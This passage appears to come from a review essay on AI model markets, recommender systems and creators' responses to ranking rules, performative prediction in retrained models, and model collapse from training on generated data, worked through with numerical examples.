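A forgetful user stays with a model after a right answer and picks at random from all seven models after a wrong one. In the long run, a model that is right with probability p gets traffic in proportion to 1/(1 − p). This gives Qwen3 24% of the traffic, below its "fair" share. Its arrival date hardly affects this result, because users remember only the last answer they received.

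A user who keeps records picks the model with the best record, except that one time in ten she picks a model at random. Once she has enough experience, she sends 91% of her questions to Qwen3. But if Qwen3 arrives late, she can discover it only through a random pick, with a 1.4% chance per question. Each simulated user asks about 50 questions after Qwen3 arrives, so about half of the record-keepers would not have tried it by the end.

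So with the same models and questions, Qwen3's long-run share can be 24% or 91%, and arriving late can lower that share by almost nothing or by a great deal. The early-entry effect occurs when users have long memories and explore little. It could be stronger if the models learned too, but in this experiment only the users learn. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulated firms that learn from their own customers, and found that an incumbent's extra data and its established reputation were each a large advantage.

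### Market share and what users get

Weighting each model's F-score by its traffic gives a rough measure of how well users were served. After the entry, this average was 41.8 when Qwen3 came late and 47.7 when it had been there from the start. It would have been 60.2 if everybody had used Qwen3, and 37.5 at "fair" shares, which are not especially fair because they send 7% of questions to the model that is most often wrong. Users did better when this market was more concentrated, because they all wanted the same thing and one model was best at it.

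Variety matters more when people want different things, but the HHI doesn't measure that either. When both streaming services play music, the HHI is 5,000. If one switches to talk, every listener gets what they want, but the HHI rises to 5,200 because the shares are no longer equal, so a regulator who looked only at concentration would prefer two music services.

Besides the HHI, Kim, Salemi and colleagues propose these measures:

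- *Market share* is the fraction of recent questions that went to a model. They compute it over a moving window, since a total over the whole run hides the ups and downs.
- *Retention* is the fraction of a user's next m choices, after she first tries a model, in which she picks it again, averaged over everyone who has tried it. If she picks it in six of her next ten choices, her retention is 0.6.
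- *Dominance* is the leading model's share minus a target share, which can be equal for all models or based on merit. For Qwen3 in the DeepSeek version, it is 29 points after the entry. The figure printed for the period before the entry, 22.7 points, uses a fair share calculated for seven models when only six were competing. The right figure is 18.3.
- *Exposure difference* is the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares. If the target is an equal share for every model, this is just the HHI minus a constant.

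Retention could reveal a specialist model with few users who nearly always come back, which market share would miss. The experiment doesn't report retention, and its designers say it is unclear how well retention separates good models from bad ones. They present all these measures as a complement to accuracy and list users' long-run utility among the things to evaluate. Reporting that utility next to market share would be a simple improvement. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, another simulated market, already measures consumer welfare directly.

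### A market as a shared test

Kim, Salemi and colleagues want to bring the method to TREC and CLEF, long-running campaigns in which research groups test their search systems on common tasks. Entrants could compete with one another, which would show which systems dominate others but make each score depend on who else took part that year. Alternatively, each could compete with a fixed set of systems supplied by the organisers, which would make results comparable across years. Entrants could also submit either stored answers or working programs. Stored answers are easy to reproduce and take little computing, but only the simulated users can then adapt. Programs can change their strategy during the competition, but they add randomness and take more computing.

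They also describe how to check whether such a simulation is realistic. Its questions should resemble those in real logs, and slowing a model down should lower its user retention. If the simulation includes models whose real market shares are known, it should rank them in roughly the same order as those shares. Nobody appears to have done that last check, or fitted the simulated users to records of how people switch between models.

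### How people really switch

In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant of 7% of users, yet it accounted for 33% of coding tasks. A simulated user with a single preference for each model, whatever the task, can't reproduce this difference.

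Companies concentrate their use even more. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more than half of the firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, so they seem to be trying out alternatives more than relying on several models.

Retention in real markets depends heavily on which users are counted. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) followed OpenRouter accounts that were trying one of five big developers for the first time. Between 41% and 58% came back within twelve weeks, but only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week. Paying subscribers are much more likely to stay. According to YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, 80.4% of American ChatGPT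 subscribers who didn't also pay for Claude were still subscribed six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who did.

People also stay with a model for reasons other than good answers. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds, and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. High retention can therefore reflect satisfaction or the effort of switching.

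The evidence on whether entering the market early helps an AI product keep its users is mixed. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people from technology forums and professional networks. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain this, but it could also be that early users who disliked ChatGPT had left. On OpenRouter, being early seems to give little protection. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the traffic there, and that none of them had existed in February. But OpenRouter's customers are the ones most ready to switch, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Large companies with tested systems probably move more slowly, while users of a developer's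 own app often change models without deciding to, because the developer changes the default.

Concentration in the real market also depends on what one counts. Between January 2024 and April 2026, Borri and colleagues found that the HHI of developers on OpenRouter fell from 1,509 to 1,117 when measured in tokens, but rose from 1,996 to 3,436 when measured in dollars. Concentration is also higher within single uses, where Demirer and colleagues found values near 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing.

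In the simulation, a newcomer can win questions only by taking them from rivals. But real demand has been growing, and Demirer and colleagues found that some successful new models took no immediate traffic from others, while new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older ones. Real users also respond to more than correct answers. Claude's daily reach rose by 34% in two weeks around Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, according to RealityMine's *The consumer AI race is ChatGPT’s to lose*.

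A more realistic simulation could draw on *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary study that estimated people's tastes from votes on LMArena. It found that tastes differ mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting. However, the voters judged anonymous answers, so their votes can show what people like but not how long they remember a bad answer.

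## Recommender systems and what creators make

In the simulated market, users could leave a model that answered badly, but the models' answers never changed. Recommender systems select songs, videos or posts from creators who do change what they make, and who earn more when their work reaches more people. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) cites research on musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules.

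Developers often test a recommender on records of what people have already watched or rated. This measures how well a ranking rule picks from the existing catalogue, but not how the rule will change the catalogue. Suppose a video site could rank by clicks or by some measure of quality. On last year's videos, ranking by clicks gets the most clicks, and it may also pick good videos, because people click on those too. But once the site ranks by clicks, a sensational title can bring a creator as many viewers as a month of extra research, so next year's videos will be different. A trial on a small share of live users doesn't measure this change either, because creators respond to the site as a whole.

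### Genre and quality

Jagadeesan and colleagues describe each user and each item by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For example, a film's two numbers might measure its comedy and drama, and a user's might measure how much she cares about each. The film's value to her is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A film with the numbers (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.6 to a user with (1, 0), who cares only about comedy, and 0.8 to a user with (0, 1), who cares only about drama. The recommender shows each user the item with the highest dot product and breaks ties at random. Many real systems calculate such numbers from ratings, though the numbers rarely correspond to a quality as easy to name as comedy.

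A vector has a direction and a length. The direction is the item's genre, and the length is its quality, so doubling the quality doubles the item's value to everybody. Each creator makes one item and earns

profit = number of users who see the item − quality^k

Here k is at least 1 and measures how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality multiplies the cost by four at k = 2 and by 16 at k = 4. The size of the audience doesn't affect the cost, because copying a digital file is almost free.

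### Why creators never settle

This model has no equilibrium in which every creator commits to one particular item, because some creator can always gain by changing its item. If two creators tie for a user, either could win that user outright by adding a tiny amount of quality at almost no cost. If there are no ties, some creator is winning users by a margin and could save money by cutting quality slightly without losing any of them.

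Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies. Take one user, two creators and k = 2, and suppose each creator picks a quality at random, with probability q² of landing below q. An item of quality q then wins the user with probability q² and costs q² to make. Its expected profit is zero for every q up to 1, so no choice in that range is better than any other. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the randomness as differences between creators, who can't see what their rivals are about to release.

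### When creators specialise

Now take two users whose tastes differ by an angle θ. At 0° they want the same thing, and at 90° they have nothing in common. Creators could all make the compromise genre halfway between the two, or they could specialise, with some leaning towards one user and some towards the other. At 60°, the compromise is 30° from each user, and the choice works out like this:

1. Suppose everybody makes the compromise. Competition drives expected profit to zero, as in the example with one user. An item of quality q costs q^k, so it must win q^k users on average, half of that from each user.
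2. One creator keeps the same quality but aims the item straight at the first user. Its value to her rises from 0.87q to q, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87. Its value to the other user falls from 0.87q to 0.5q.
3. The chance of winning a user grows with the kth power of the item's value to that user. At k = 3, the creator's chance with the first user goes up by 54% and her chance with the second falls by 81%, so her expected audience shrinks by 13%. At k = 6, the first chance more than doubles and the second almost vanishes, and her expected audience grows by 20%. (This holds for items of modest quality, since no chance can exceed 100%.)

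The compromise therefore survives at k = 3 but not at k = 6. To find the exact threshold, consider a very slight lean. What it gains with one user almost exactly cancels what it loses with the other, so the result depends on whether the kth power of the cosine curves upwards at an angle of θ/2. It does so when k is above

k* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

| Angle between the users | Threshold k* | Cost of doubling quality at the threshold |
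|---|---|---|
| 30° | 14.9 | about 31,000 times |
| 45° | 6.8 | about 114 times |
| 60° | 4 | 16 times |
| 90° | 2 | 4 times |

When production costs rise steeply with quality, a creator can please a user more cheaply by matching that user's taste than by raising quality for everyone. If users have similar tastes, costs would have to rise extremely fast before any creator specialised.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also give a condition for any number of users. For an item of quality 1, the score is the product, across users, of its value to each user raised to the power k. For a mixture of such items, these powers are averaged for each user before being multiplied across users. The compromise survives only if no mixture scores higher than the best single item. This condition doesn't depend on the number of creators. When the compromise survives, it is the genre that maximises the product of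 the users' values. This protects minorities to some extent, because the product is zero if any user's value is zero.

Above the threshold, with two equal groups of users and any finite number of creators, the equilibrium contains infinitely many blends of the two groups' tastes. It can shrink to two genres only in the limit of infinitely many creators, and each genre still leans slightly towards the other group's taste unless the groups have nothing in common.

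### How specialisation creates profit

When all creators make the same genre, none of them makes a profit on average. In equilibrium, every item that creators are willing to make must earn the same average profit. These items include some of almost no quality, which cost nothing to make and attract no users, so that average profit is zero.

Specialisation changes this. With two users at 90°, two creators and k = 4, both creators make items of quality 0.84 at equilibrium and vary only the genre. An item that leans towards comedy is more likely to win the comedy fan and less likely to win the drama fan, and the two chances always add up to one. Each creator therefore wins one user on average, has a production cost of 0.84⁴ = 0.5, and keeps a profit of 0.5. For other values of k above 2, the profit is 1 − 2/k. Neither creator can increase its profit by raising quality. For example, 10% more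 quality would win at most 21% more users but increase the production cost by 46%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users gain from specialisation. In this example, the answer depends on the number of creators. If the platform could insist on the compromise genre, the average value to each user would compare as follows:

| | Two creators | Very many creators |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody makes the compromise | 0.75 | 0.67 |
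| Creators specialise | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With two creators, users lose more from weaker competition than they gain from a better match, but with very many creators, each genre has enough rivals to keep quality up. More variety on a platform therefore doesn't prove that its users are better off.

The researchers also applied the theory to MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They estimated that the threshold for specialisation falls as the platform describes each user with more numbers. This technical setting could therefore affect the range of films that get made. But the data don't include film-makers, and the researchers assumed the costs, so the results show only that viewers' tastes are varied enough for specialisation to be plausible.

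### Less random recommendations

Creators may care about how many people see their work and also how much those people engage with it, through clicks, watch time, comments and similar activity. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) studies creators who each divide a fixed amount of effort among the features that users care about. It proves that at equilibrium each creator puts all of that effort into a single feature. A closer match between an item and users' interests helps the creator in two ways, because the platform shows the item to more of the right users and those users then engage with it more.

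In the simplest case, each user wants only one kind of content, and the platform shows items in proportion to how well they match the user's taste. Creators then divide among the kinds of content in roughly the same proportions as the audience. If 60% of listeners want music and 40% want talk, six out of ten creators make music and four make talk.

The platform can also choose items by the noisy-choice formula, where the amount of noise is called the temperature. In an experiment with 100 creators and user vectors from MovieLens, all the creators concentrated on the most popular feature at a temperature of 100, because what they made hardly affected who saw it. Creators began to specialise at around 10 and specialised most at 0.01. Both creators and users did best at the lowest temperature.

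The model counts a user's engagement as both her benefit and the creator's reward, so users' and creators' interests could hardly conflict, and the model leaves out clickbait. The low temperatures that serve users best also make the market less stable. Acharya and colleagues looked for a stable outcome by letting creators respond to one another in turn. They found one in all 360 trials at temperatures of 0.1 and above, in 342 at 0.01, and in only 269 when each user always saw the best match.

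### Clickbait and quality together

Engagement and benefit come apart in the model of Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Creators can invest in quality, which users like, and in gaming, which means tricks such as sensational titles. Both increase engagement, but gaming is cheaper and makes the content less pleasant to use. A simple version is

engagement = quality + gaming

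user's benefit = quality − gaming / t + a

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and a is what she gets from content that took no effort. She leaves if her benefit would be negative, and the platform never shows her such content.

Suppose that t = 2 and a = 1, that gaming is free, and that a unit of quality costs as much as one user is worth. A creator whose content has no quality can add two units of gaming before the user leaves, while one whose content has one unit of quality can add four. More gaming brings more engagement, so each creator adds as much as the user will tolerate, and the highest-quality content is also the most manipulative. Immorlica and colleagues call quality and gaming complements because raising quality lets a creator add more gaming without losing the user.

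With two creators, the three ranking rules they compare give these results:

| Platform ranks by | Average quality seen | User's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality does, but the tricks creators use to raise engagement cancel all of its value to users. Under random choice, creators put no effort into quality or tricks, and users still get the value of effortless content, which is 1 here. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users than engagement ranking whenever users are alike and effortless content has positive value. If effortless content is worth nothing to users, they get zero under both engagement ranking and random choice. Ranking by quality is an idealised comparison, since platforms can't observe quality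 directly.

When users differ in their tolerance, it is less clear which rule is better. With two types of user, ranking by engagement is better than random choice in some cases and worse in others. Ranking by engagement can also hurt the platform. If there are many types of user with well-separated tolerances, a creator can realistically compete for only one type, and invests only as much as that small audience is worth. Immorlica and colleagues construct such a market, in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does. This result depends on creators changing what they make, since ranking by quality could not produce more engagement on a fixed set of items.

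They also prove that making clickbait more expensive can lower quality, because creators spend money on it that could have gone into the content. They suggest that platforms might therefore publish their ranking rules, which would make gaming cheaper. In the example, raising the cost of a unit of gaming to a tenth of the cost of a unit of quality lowers the average quality seen from 0.67 to 0.39, but slightly raises the user's benefit, from 0 to 0.01. Users never benefited from the extra quality, so the result is a poor reason to make clickbait easier.

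Immorlica and colleagues' evidence is a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured gaming by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed, 0.09 in the chronological feed, and practically zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. These correlations are weak. Favourites are also a form of engagement, so anger that attracts favourites would produce the same pattern even if angry tweets were no better than others.

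### Platforms that learn too slowly

Creators who release new work every week have another reason to put less effort into it. A platform usually recommends a new item before its quality is known, so effort today benefits the creator only through later recommendations. Standard learning algorithms favour creators with good records but give each new item less weight as time goes on. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, prove that creators' effort therefore falls towards zero on platforms that use these algorithms.

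If cost is the square of effort, a creator values next week's audience at 90% of this week's, and the platform's learning rate at step t is 1/√t, their bound limits effort to at most 9/√t. That is 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.009 after a million. The algorithms reach good decisions only when the quality of content doesn't depend on the algorithms themselves.

Hu and colleagues propose permanently dropping any creator whose work falls below a threshold. With ten creators, each can expect a tenth of next week's audience, which is worth 0.09 today. That covers the cost of an effort of 0.3, so a threshold just below 0.3 keeps everyone working at that level until the final week. If the threshold is above 0.3, creators prefer to save the money and be dropped. A more elaborate version assigns each creator an audience and a separate threshold. Creators who face less competition for their users can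 then afford more effort, and the threat of removal stops them from keeping the extra income as profit.

To set these thresholds, the platform has to know creators' costs and patience and see the quality of all content after release. If it measured quality by engagement, creators could meet the standard with clickbait. Hu and colleagues say that real platforms are unlikely to use the exact algorithms they analysed. They conclude more generally that a platform has to react quickly to changes in quality if it wants creators to keep quality up.

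### What publishers did when Facebook changed its ranking

The best-known example of creators responding to an algorithm comes from Facebook's algorithm change in January 2018. Facebook wanted to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, which it measured in points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like was worth one point, a reaction five, and a significant comment 30. An argument in the comments could therefore earn a post far more points than likes did.

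Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained describe how publishers and political parties responded. The head of BuzzFeed complained that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm change. Facebook's own researchers concluded that publishers and parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism. These are first-hand accounts of the mechanism in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, but BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had reason to blame the algorithm, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate.

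Counts of actual posts show a less dramatic change. Media Matters' *Under Facebook's new algorithm, conservative meme pages are outperforming all political news* reports that right-leaning meme pages posted fewer links per week after Facebook announced the new algorithm in 2018, and later gained more interactions. Media Matters is an advocacy group, and its before-and-after comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other events that year.

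Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared the traffic that 136 news sites received from Facebook between August 2017 and March 2018 with their traffic from Twitter, which served as a control. They found no detectable effect of the friends-and-family change, though the estimate is compatible with anything from a 19% fall to a 14% rise. A change the month before, which demoted posts that beg for likes and shares, cut Facebook traffic by about 14% relative to Twitter. That result is fragile too, because a check on the two months before the change found a fall of about 20%, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the effect. Chiou and Tucker also found some evidence that sites skilled in search optimisation recovered sooner. This suggests that these sites adapted, but the study did not measure what they published.

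*Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examined German newspapers' posts after Facebook's updates of December 2013 and August 2014, which were meant to show users more high-quality news. It reports that each paper's posts became less concentrated on particular political viewpoints, by about half a standard deviation. An algorithm can therefore encourage publishers to post more varied political content.

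The clearest causal evidence comes from Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, who matched the print and online headlines of eleven large American newspapers with their Facebook posts. The print headline shows how the paper presents a story when no algorithm is involved. Shen scored slant by counting phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. Over the next three weeks:

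- The gap in slant between posts and print headlines narrowed for political stories. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in print went with an extra 0.71 points of gap. Afterwards, the figure was 0.41.
- Posts got about 27% fewer views, but the share of viewers who engaged with them didn't change. The algorithm had changed, and readers' tastes apparently had not.
- The papers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of their posts stayed the same.

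Placebo tests on other dates found no such effect. The result shows that editors responded within weeks, but posts closer to the print wording are not necessarily more neutral. In the same three weeks, posts about stories with slanted print headlines became more slanted relative to other posts, as one would expect if editors were changing the print wording less. The score is also crude. One *New York Times* post scored as strongly left-leaning because it said "Affordable Care Act" where the print headline had "Care Act".

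Shen then modeled readers, the algorithm and newspapers, and estimated that about 90% of the extra slant online would disappear if the algorithm stopped giving slant additional weight. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about how editors plan ahead, so it is much less certain than the result of the three-week comparison.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that publishers respond to ranking rules. They don't test the theory's finer predictions, which depend on how steeply costs rise with quality and how much clickbait people will tolerate. None of the studies measured either in a way that would determine k or t. Newspapers are also unusual creators, because they have staff whose job is to follow the algorithms and a print edition that limits how far they can change their content to suit the ranking. A teenager who makes videos alone might respond faster, or might not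 understand the ranking at all.

### Human work and generated work

Language models now make some recommendations. When someone asks a chatbot for a hotel, the model picks a few names, so hotels, like film-makers, have a reason to adapt to whatever gets them picked. If two chatbots favour different hotels, a hotel may have to adapt its text to each of them. Analyses that model a single recommender leave out this extra work.

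Generative AI also changes what it costs creators to make content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator can make content by hand at a cost, use a generator for free, or leave. Handmade content matches its creator's taste, and creators' tastes are distributed like the audience's. The generator produces some kinds of content more often than others, and creators can't steer it. Content earns more when there is little of its kind relative to the number of people who want it.

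A version with two genres shows how the market becomes distorted. Suppose that 60% of the audience and of the creators prefer music and 40% prefer talk, and that the generator makes music 90% of the time. Suppose also that a handmade item costs half of what the average item would earn if supply matched demand, and that engagement grows with the square root of supply. Creators who prefer music all use the generator. So do most of those who prefer talk, until talk is scarce enough to be worth making by hand. At equilibrium, about 27% of the talk creators work by hand, and talk makes up only 20% of the content although 40% of the audience wants it. Total engagement is about 2.5% below the best possible, but the loss falls entirely on people who want talk, while music fans have more to choose from than before.

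The problem would disappear if creators could ask the generator for talk. Chaimanowong assumes that steering a generator towards a personal vision takes effort, and so treats it as a separate activity. Raghavan's word-game tests give this assumption some support, since different prompts barely changed which answers a model favoured. But a creator can choose between music and talk with one word in a prompt, so the theory fits finer differences of style better than whole genres.

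Evidence on what is happening to human creators is only starting to appear. Chaimanowong cites a 2026 study by Kim, Jin and Lee, which found that creators who don't adopt AI suffer a particularly large loss of viewers' attention, while some adopters have cut their costs. This gives the remaining creators a reason to adopt AI, even if viewers would prefer a platform with more handmade work. What happens to human creators also matters to AI developers, who rely on them for training data.

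Paying creators more is one remedy, but the payment rule also affects what they make. The image library Shutterstock shares licensing revenue with contributors according to how much they have contributed. If a platform with such a rule can't detect generated images, people can increase their share by uploading large numbers of them. Chaimanowong's alternative is to base payment on the kind of content and how much of it the platform already has. The platform then pays extra for scarce and valuable kinds, whether a person or an AI made them. In the model, this leads to more handmade work and raises the platform's profit, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI. In the example, the platform would pay extra for talk. A real platform would first have to find out which kinds of content people want but can't find, which is hard to tell from records of what they watched.

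## Models retrained on data that models have shaped

Recommenders change what people watch, and many other predictive models also change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants who seem likely to default. The higher payments push some of them into default, and the bank's new records seem to confirm its prediction.

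### A forecast that doubles the default rate

Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank made no predictions, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate through higher interest. The default rate is then 10 + 0.5 × the prediction. The bank trains its first model on old records and retrains each time new ones come in:

| Round | Predicted default rate | Default rate that follows |
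|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| In the long run | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the predicted and actual default rates halves every round, so the model appears to the bank to be improving. In the end the predicted rate is exactly right, but twice as many people default as would have without the model.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its own use. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the population as it is once the model is in use. The optimal model minimises

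performative risk(θ) = average loss of θ over D(θ)

and takes into account that D changes with θ. Retraining ignores this. It looks for the model with the lowest loss on the population that the previous model left behind.

In the bank example, the two kinds of model make very different predictions. Suppose we score each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The stable prediction of 20% has an average loss of 0.16. A prediction of 0% has a loss of 0.10, the lowest possible, because 10% of people then default. Retraining never leads to this prediction, because on any fixed set of records the bank does better by predicting the default rate it has observed.

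Here the optimal model is also the best one for borrowers, but only by coincidence. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a 50% forecast of heads gives a 70% chance of heads, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by two points. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The forecast with the lowest loss is 83%, although the chance of heads is then only 77%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. If heads stood for a default, the optimal model would cause more defaults than the stable one.

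Retraining converges in the bank example because a one-point change in the prediction changes the outcome by less than a point. If it changed the outcome by 1.2 points, predictions would go from 10% to 22% to 36% and keep rising. People can also respond in the opposite direction, as when drivers avoid a road because heavy traffic is forecast. If each point of forecast traffic removed a point of real traffic, forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population responds weakly enough and the loss function is smooth and has a single, well-defined minimum. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other.

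Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which a developer can search for the optimal one directly. To do this, the developer has to learn how people respond to models it hasn't deployed yet, and a fixed dataset doesn't contain that information. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some methods that aim for stability may favour models that produce less varied data, which can increase bias.

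### Providers that learn from their own customers

The bank in the example has no competitors. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020), in *Competing AI*, study several providers who each learn only from the users who choose them, as Yelp learns from reviews that people leave on Yelp and not on Tripadvisor. Their simulation works like this:

1. Each provider trains a model on a few randomly chosen examples.
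2. A user arrives, and every provider makes a prediction. The user is e^α times as likely to pick a provider whose prediction is right as one whose prediction is wrong.
3. The chosen provider adds that user's data to its training set.

A small initial difference between providers can then grow. Suppose two groups of users, A and B, are the same size. One provider is right for 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and its rival is right for 50% of A and 60% of B. At α = 2, a provider that is right is 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one that is wrong. If the providers' errors are independent, 54% of the first provider's new data will come from group A, which makes its model better for that group. Once it is right for 90% of A and 40% of B, and its rival has the reverse figures, 69% of its new data come from A.

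In Ginart and colleagues' simulation, providers came to specialise without planning to. With four providers, a dataset of hand postures and users who were good at choosing, one provider became good at recognising "stop", another at fists and another at counting fingers, while the fourth's strength was split between pointing and grabbing. With eight providers and income data, one came to predict best for men and another for women.

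Specialising made each provider less accurate over the whole population than if it had received the same amount of data from random users. This didn't necessarily hurt users, because they only need the provider they pick to be right. As the number of providers grew, the predictions users received first became more accurate and then, in some tests, less accurate, because each provider got a smaller share of a fixed amount of data. In the hand-posture test with nearest-neighbour models, which copy the answer from the most similar examples they have seen, users received the most accurate predictions with 16 providers.

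Test scores therefore get worse while users may gain, the reverse of the outcome in the market that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe. The main difference is that all providers in that market have the same data, while in *Competing AI* the data themselves make providers specialise. Ginart and colleagues leave out reputation and assume that every user supplies data. A real provider could also buy data to fix a weak spot, so specialisation would probably be less extreme in practice.

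### Training on generated text and images

Developers also collect text and images made by other models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about training on model output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of successors, each on text from the model before it. Later models began to produce text that the original would never have produced, a kind of decline called model collapse.

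Chance alone can remove rare material from training data. Suppose 1% of texts are about a certain disease, and a model that reproduces this share perfectly generates 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. If that happens, no later model in the series can learn about it. With 1,000 texts the chance is only 0.004%, but the share still drifts a little with every generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error: models that are too simple to represent the data, and training methods that don't find the best fit.

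In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually keep old data when they collect new data. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Loss rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

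They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If each synthetic dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error. If developers keep all the data, round i adds only 1/i² as much. If they replace the data but make each synthetic dataset larger than the last, round i adds 1/i. Taking the first model's error as 1, total error grows as follows:

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Keep everything |
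|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The total never exceeds 1.65 if developers keep all the data. Image models did less well in the experiments. Their error rose slowly even with all the data kept, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* means error that stops falling as it should when the dataset grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and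 then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that keeping data prevents collapse. The original OPT-125M result is ambiguous in the same way, because the loss measure rose at first but settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting level.

Later results suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters a lot. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that adding rephrased natural text to the training data did no harm in a single round of training, but adding textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when most of the data were natural.

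### How much real data is enough?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues add no real data after the first round, but people keep writing, and a developer who collects new pages from the web gets human and generated text mixed together. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this case for a model that only has to estimate the average and spread of a bell curve. It keeps all its data and can't tell which are real. Its estimates converge on the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

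sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

If every batch is the same size, the second factor shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without bound, so any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough.

It may take a very long time, though. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimate of a bell curve's average improves at the normal rate when less than half of each new batch is synthetic, and more slowly above that. Their update rule implies that halving the squared error takes twice as many rounds at the normal rate, four times as many if 75% of each batch is synthetic, and 32 times as many if 90% is. The web's synthetic share of 25% is below half, but the share among new pages may be higher, and a bell curve is much easier to learn than human knowledge.

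Models also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. In its example, one model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second learns from that model and from a reliable source, but collapses too because the errors it takes in keep growing. A third learns entirely from synthetic data but doesn't collapse, because the chain of models behind it leads back to reliable sources. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of collapse from the share of synthetic data in its own training set alone, and also needs to know where the other models' training data came from.

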